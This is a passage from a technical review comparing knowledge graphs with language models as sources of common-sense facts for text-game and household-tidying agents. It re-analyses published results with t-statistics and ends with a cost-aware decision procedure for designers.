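On medium games with unseen objects, the Numberbatch agent of Murugesan and colleagues scored 0.80 ± 0.04 (mean ± standard deviation) without the automatic graph and 0.71 ± 0.09 with it. With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is √((0.04² + 0.09²)/10), or 0.031. The t-statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, −0.09 / 0.031 = −2.9. The same calculation works for the results of Höpner and colleagues, who also ran each agent ten times.

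| What the researchers added | Score without | Score with | Difference | t | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic graph, original TWC | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.71 ± 0.09 | −0.09 | −2.9 | −0.16 to −0.02 |
| WordNet classes, modified TWC | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | +0.09 | 5.3 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Location relations, modified TWC | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | +0.01 | 0.4 | −0.04 to 0.06 |

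If there were no real difference, t would fall outside about ±2.2 less than 5% of the time, so the gain from WordNet classes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The location relations may have had no effect, though the interval is also consistent with a modest gain.

The drop with the automatic graph is less certain than it looks. Because the published figures are rounded, t could be anywhere from −2.4 to −3.4. Murugesan and colleagues' results also include twelve comparisons between an agent with the automatic graph and the same agent without it, so one large difference could easily turn up by chance. After a strict correction for twelve comparisons, this drop would not be significant, but the WordNet result still would be. The number of steps didn't get worse either, falling from 34.5 to 33.4, with a t of about −1.0.

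The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores are roughly bell-shaped. The second assumption may not hold, because scores can't exceed 1 and a single collapsed run can make them very lopsided. The runs also train on the same games, so the intervals don't cover the uncertainty from choosing those games. The scores from each run would allow a better analysis than means and standard deviations.

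A large t also doesn't explain why the score changed. For the WordNet classes, the best evidence that the facts mattered comes from the badly matched DBpedia tree, which happened to serve as a partly shuffled graph. The same residual method learned more slowly with it, so extra networks alone don't guarantee an improvement. But that comparison covers only learning speed, so a properly shuffled WordNet tree would still be worth testing with unseen objects.

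### Diagnosing a result

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A shuffled graph helps as much as the real one | The extra network, or noise in training | Retrain with empty, shuffled and real graphs |
| The gain disappears when both agents use Numberbatch | The embeddings already contain the knowledge | Use the same vectors for text and nodes in every agent |
| The agent does far better than it does in other games | The graph contains the answers | Take the correct answers from another source |
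| Only the hand-picked graph helps | Poor retrieval | Print the retrieved triples for each object |
| Objects without a useful fact improve just as much | Something other than the facts | Split the results by whether the fact was present |
| The gain appears only with familiar objects | Memorised games | Test many more unseen objects |
| A language model does as well without the triples | The model already knows the facts | Remove the triples and let the model answer freely |

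## Choosing between a knowledge graph and a language model

A 2026 language model has been trained on an enormous number of sentences about oranges, refrigerators and fruit bowls. Adding a graph to an agent built on such a model makes sense only if the graph contains facts the model lacks or makes the agent cheaper to run or easier to correct.

The choice was less obvious in 2021. Murugesan and colleagues tested GPT-2 and BERT in TWC without tuning, and neither matched the human players. In medium games with unseen objects, BERT did about as well as the trained GloVe agent and much worse than the agent with Numberbatch embeddings. Unlike BERT, the Numberbatch agent had practised the games, but its word vectors, built partly from ConceptNet, were clearly competitive with the language models of the time.

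### Inferring what the text leaves out

Researchers were already using language models to supply facts to smaller agents. In *Playing Text-Based Games with Common Sense*, Dambekodi, Frazier and colleagues (2020) tried this in *9:05*, a text adventure in which the player has to shower, put on clean clothes and drive to work. Finishing takes 25 to 30 specific actions, and the game gives its only point at the end. An agent would almost never finish by chance, so the researchers added a point for each of six early steps, including entering the bathroom (the second) and getting into the shower (the sixth).

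They started from KG-A2C, an agent that extracts triples about the state of the game from the text and discards any command that names an object missing from those triples. If the program fails to extract "shower", the agent can't use the shower. They compared three additions to this agent:

- COMET, a language model trained on ConceptNet, suggests what a place is likely to have, such as a shower in a bathroom, and the agent adds these guesses to its graph.
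- ALBERT, a variant of BERT tuned for answering questions, answers questions about the scene, and the agent turns the answers into triples.
- BERT ranks the candidate commands by how naturally they follow the earlier ones, without adding any triples.

With the game's ordinary text, the unmodified agent got stuck after entering the bathroom. The agent with BERT's ranking sometimes reached five points but did no better on average. The agents with COMET and ALBERT reliably got past the shower.

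The researchers then deleted every mention of the sink, toilet and shower from the bathroom description. The objects were still in the game, and the player had to use all three. The agents with COMET and ALBERT still completed the bathroom tasks, while the other two never got beyond two points. BERT's ranking did not help because the agent had discarded the necessary commands before BERT could rank them.

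This is good evidence that inferred facts can make up for gaps in the text, although it comes from four runs of a single game. It is a poor comparison of a graph with a language model, since COMET is itself a language model trained on ConceptNet. COMET added only HasA relations. ALBERT needed less training to finish the bathroom, which Dambekodi and colleagues attribute to its wider range of questions.

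An agent built on a modern language model doesn't need a knowledge graph, because it can type "enter shower" even when the text doesn't mention a shower. It can also be wrong, for instance when the bathroom has only a bath.

### Photographs in place of ConceptNet

People rarely write down that a dirty fork goes in the dishwasher, but a photograph of a loaded dishwasher shows it. *Commonsense Knowledge from Scene Graphs for Textual Environments* (Tanaka, Kimura and Tatsubori, 2022) therefore replaces ConceptNet in the TWC agent with Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that people have labelled with triples such as (fork, in, dishwasher). The set of triples for one photograph is called a scene graph.

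Visual Genome has 662,934 distinct triples, and its most common relations are spatial ones such as "on" and "in". The ConceptNet data that Tanaka and colleagues used has 298,394. To estimate how many triples were relevant to TWC, they added the GloVe vectors of the two items in each pair and counted the pairs whose sum was close to that of one of the 132 triples in the hand-picked graph. Visual Genome had 58,005 such pairs and ConceptNet had 11,550.

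Part of that gap is due to a difference in size. Relative to the number of triples, the figures are roughly 9% and 4%. The measure is also generous, because a shirt on a chair and a shirt in a wardrobe are both pairs of clothing and furniture.

One agent trained with Visual Genome alone. Another trained for 100 episodes with ConceptNet and then for 100 more with Visual Genome. All the others trained for 100 episodes. The table gives the mean normalised score with unseen objects and the standard deviation over five runs.

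| Source of the graph | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet, automatic | 0.88 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| ConceptNet, hand-picked | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| Visual Genome | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.14 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| ConceptNet, then Visual Genome | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.13 ± 0.05 |

Tanaka and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that scene graphs make the agent robust to unseen objects. In medium games, Visual Genome's lead over ConceptNet is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.07, so it could easily be chance. The combined agent's lead of 0.13 is more convincing, but that agent trained for twice as long. In hard games, both agents with Visual Genome scored below the one with ConceptNet. We also can't tell from the comparison whether either source helped, because it has no agent without a graph.

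Two features of the method probably limited the gain. The graph attention layers do not use relation names, so they did not pass the difference between "in" and "under" to the agent. Photographs also show where objects are rather than where they belong. Many show shoes on the floor and plates on the table, which are the kinds of misplaced objects a TWC agent has to put away.

In the original TWC experiments, the GloVe agent with the hand-picked graph scored 0.89 in easy games and 0.71 in medium ones, compared with 0.69 and 0.55 in Tanaka and colleagues' experiments. Tanaka and colleagues think their agent overfitted to the few triples it had in training. But they also used GloVe vectors for the graph's nodes, whereas the original agent used Numberbatch, so some of the apparent benefit of hand-picked links may have come from the Numberbatch vectors.

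### Text games without a graph in 2026

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) tests language models as agents on 122 tasks from five collections of text games. The late 2026 version covers 76 model configurations. Each model gets a short prompt with instructions to aim for the highest score and reply with a single command. It can get help from the game, but it gets no list of valid commands and no external graph. It has 100 steps per game, and scores run from 0 to 100.

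Three of the collections are especially relevant. TextWorldExpress has 16 games, including one TWC game. ALFWorld has 12 household tasks, such as heating or cleaning an object and putting it away. Jericho has 54 adventures that people wrote for human players.

| Model | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 22.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 22.2 |
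| GPT-5.4 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.2 | 31.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Claude Fable 5 averaged 100 over the 16 TextWorldExpress games, so it earned every point in the TWC game. The other models' averages are much weaker evidence of how they did on TWC. A model that earned half the points in TWC and every point in the other 15 games would average 96.9, almost the same as Claude Opus 5. Nine of the 16 games are versions of Simon Says, in which the model only has to repeat the commands it is given.

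Claude Fable 5's perfect score calls for caution because it comes from a single run, whereas most models played each game five times. The TWC game also isn't the original test with unseen objects, and few household goods would be unseen to a model whose training data covers most of them. A model might also find the right places by trial and error within 100 steps, so the number of steps it took would be informative. The results show that a strong model can do without a graph, but they don't rule out that a graph would make it quicker, because no model played with one.

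In Jericho, GPT-6 Astra had the best score within 100 steps, at 24.9. An agent following a published solution for 100 steps would score 58.2, which is a fairer ceiling than a score of 100. With 500 steps, GPT-6 Astra reached 66.9 and the published solutions reached 95.8.

According to Cui and colleagues, the main bottleneck for language models in text adventures is choosing actions that lead towards the goal. Even models that reason before acting ran out of steps in 96.4% of their Jericho games, and about half of those games included repeated cycles of actions. Missing facts about objects seem to be a smaller problem. At the start of *Zork I*, for example, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary includes the words "I know the classic walkthrough".

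Cui and colleagues also built programs that detect two simpler kinds of mistake: repeating a command that has already failed, and referring to something that isn't there. The model may have invented the thing, or it may no longer exist or be in another room. The ten best models made between 4.4 and 9.5 of these mistakes per game, and the median model made 32. ConceptNet can't help with an orange that the agent left in another room, but a belief graph of the current game might.

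### What small models lack

A model can score zero in ALFWorld even if it can correctly state that a mug goes in a cupboard, because it has to write valid commands with little guidance when one fails, and it gets no credit until the whole task is complete. A score of zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, needs a graph of household facts.

Results on the Simon Says games support this reading. The games require no knowledge of objects, yet models' average scores on them had a correlation of 0.79 with their overall TALES scores. A low TALES score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks household knowledge. The correlation doesn't prove that following instructions is the whole difficulty, because general ability affects both scores.

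Cui and colleagues also varied the prompt for Qwen3-8B, another small model, in TextWorld's cooking games. It scored 18% with the standard prompt, 32% with command templates and 39% with a list of the valid commands at each step. None of these prompts added facts about food or kitchens. A designer whose small model performs poorly should therefore provide a list of valid commands before trying a graph.

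A graph may then help the model choose from the list, much as counting ConceptNet links helped RoBERTa with CommonsenseQA. CommonsenseQA's questions are based on ConceptNet, so a graph would probably help less in an ordinary home.

Any comparison of agents with and without a graph also has to keep the format of the replies the same. When Claude Opus 4.8 played Jericho games without a dedicated tool for submitting commands, 478 of the 1,100 replies that Cui and colleagues checked went on to make up the game's response and further turns. In matching games, the average best score was 5.3% without the tool and 38.9% with it. If adding triples to a prompt changes how a model formats its replies, that effect could far outweigh anything the triples contribute.

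### WordCraft and learning from experience

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested a language-model agent on WordCraft without a knowledge graph. The agent succeeded in 55% of tasks at first and in 64% once it could consult its own past successes. These figures aren't comparable with the 2020 results because the agents learned in different ways.

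The agent makes a plan, then reasons about each observation before it acts. When it succeeds, it stores the goal, the plan and every step in a database. In a new task, it retrieves the stored attempts whose text embeddings are closest to those of its current goal, plan and reasoning. The language model uses these attempts as examples, without any change to its weights.

Not every success is a good example, since an agent can succeed despite some bad decisions. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore score each stored attempt τ by how well later tasks went when the agent retrieved it:

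Q(τ) = Σ_i o_i f_i(τ) / Σ_i f_i(τ)

Here o_i is 1 if the agent succeeded in task i and 0 if it failed, and f_i(τ) is the number of times it retrieved τ during that task. If the agent retrieved an attempt six times during a task it succeeded in and twice during one it failed, Q is 6/8, or 0.75. For each training task, this method keeps only the successful attempt with the highest Q.

Unlike ConceptNet's weights, Q roughly measures whether an example is useful for the task. It is imprecise because an example retrieved mainly in easy tasks will get a high Q whatever it contains.

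In ALFWorld, stored successes raised the agent's success rate from 73% to 89%, and choosing them more carefully raised it to 93%. This helped more than replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o, which suggests that the agent lacked experience with the game more than it lacked general knowledge.

WordCraft seems to be similar. A language model's general knowledge isn't enough to determine which of several sensible combinations the game's designer chose, so seeing some of the designer's other recipes is more useful. GPT-4o-mini is also old by late-2026 standards, so 64% isn't necessarily the limit for language models.

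### WordNet against a language model

In the *TidyBot* experiments, Wu and colleagues also tested a language model on the objects they had matched through WordNet. They gave a GPT-3 model examples of where a person keeps things and had it write a short summary of that person's habits, which it then used to decide where new objects should go. It chose the right place 91.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the WordNet method.

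A gap of almost 24 percentage points over so many placements isn't due to chance. Much of the gap must come from the summary, though, which can include rules about colour. The experiment compares two complete methods and doesn't test whether the language model would have done better with WordNet's facts in its prompt.

Suppose a strong language model correctly places 190 of 200 objects. A perfect knowledge graph could then correct only ten mistakes. In TWC, 12.2% of the correct object-location pairs match a single ConceptNet triple, so if these ten objects are typical, ConceptNet has the right location for about one of them. If bad triples, such as the one that puts oranges in Florida, caused the model to misplace two of the other 190, adding the graph would increase the total number of mistakes.

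For a weak model that places only 100 of the 200 objects correctly, the same reasoning gives about 12 corrections, or 6 percentage points, which could be worth having. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that ConceptNet covers the objects the model misplaces as well as it covers the rest. Objects that a language model gets wrong tend to be rare or new, and ConceptNet's entries for such objects are sparse. Its last release was in 2020, so a current language model is usually the better source for a recent gadget.

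None of this applies to a graph that the designer or owner writes. A family may call its slippers "boats". No public graph contains that fact, and a language model won't have it unless someone supplies it. A single triple, (boats, IsA, slippers), lets the model apply its existing knowledge of slippers. This is worth testing, because a model may repeat a class relation without using it to choose a location.

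### A decision procedure

The following order puts the cheapest checks first.

1. **Test the language model alone.** Collect at least a hundred objects from the kind of home where the agent will work, and ask the people who live there where each one belongs. Give the model a list of valid commands and record both its score and its number of steps. If it mostly repeats failed commands or loses track of objects, improve its record of the current state instead of adding ConceptNet. A public graph is worth considering only if the model often misjudges what an object is or where people keep it.

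2. **Consider where the agent will run.** An agent with a reliable connection can use a large model and probably doesn't need a public graph. An agent that has to work offline may be limited to a small model or a small trained policy, and a graph is more likely to help those. For a trained policy, Numberbatch embeddings and checked WordNet classes have the best results behind them. For a small language model, try a few relevant triples in the prompt and compare the results with and without them.

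3. **Let a large model write the graph if the small one needs help.** A designer can ask a large model once for the class and usual location of every object in the home, then store the answers as triples. At ten seconds each, a person could check one location for each of 190 objects in about half an hour. The small agent can then use the list offline. This avoids most of the trouble with matching names and choosing between meanings, since the large model can see that the jumper is wet and on a patio chair.

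4. **Work out the cost of a whole game.** Suppose each step adds 60 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the agent sends the full history every time. A game of 30 steps then uses 60 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 27,900 input tokens, while a game of 15 steps uses 7,200. If 200 tokens of triples at every step halve the length of the game, the total is 10,200. A graph can therefore pay for itself even when the score is already perfect. The saving is smaller if the provider charges less for repeated text or the agent summarises its history, and it disappears if the triples don't shorten the game.

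5. **Write down the private facts.** Neither a public graph nor a language model knows which drawer holds a particular person's passport. These facts have to come from the household, and a short list of triples is a convenient way to store them. If there are only a few dozen, they can all go in the prompt, and no retrieval program is necessary. A larger collection needs one, along with a check that it finds the right entry when someone uses a nickname.

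6. **Decide who needs to inspect and correct the agent.** If putting something in the wrong place could be dangerous, as with medicines or cleaning products, store the permitted locations explicitly and have ordinary software reject any command that breaks them. A person can read and change such a list. Adding a correction to a language model's prompt is just as quick, but someone then has to test whether the model follows it in different situations. For fruit and socks, a correction in the prompt is usually enough.

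7. **Give local custom priority over the typical case.** ConceptNet and language models both reflect what most people do, so they are likely to make the same mistake in a household that keeps its bread in the refrigerator. Adding ConceptNet as a second opinion would only make the wrong answer look better supported. The agent should check the household's own facts first, starting with those about the specific object and then those about its class, and use the language model's general knowledge only when neither applies. If someone keeps moving the bread back to the refrigerator, the agent should ask whether to store that as a new fact.
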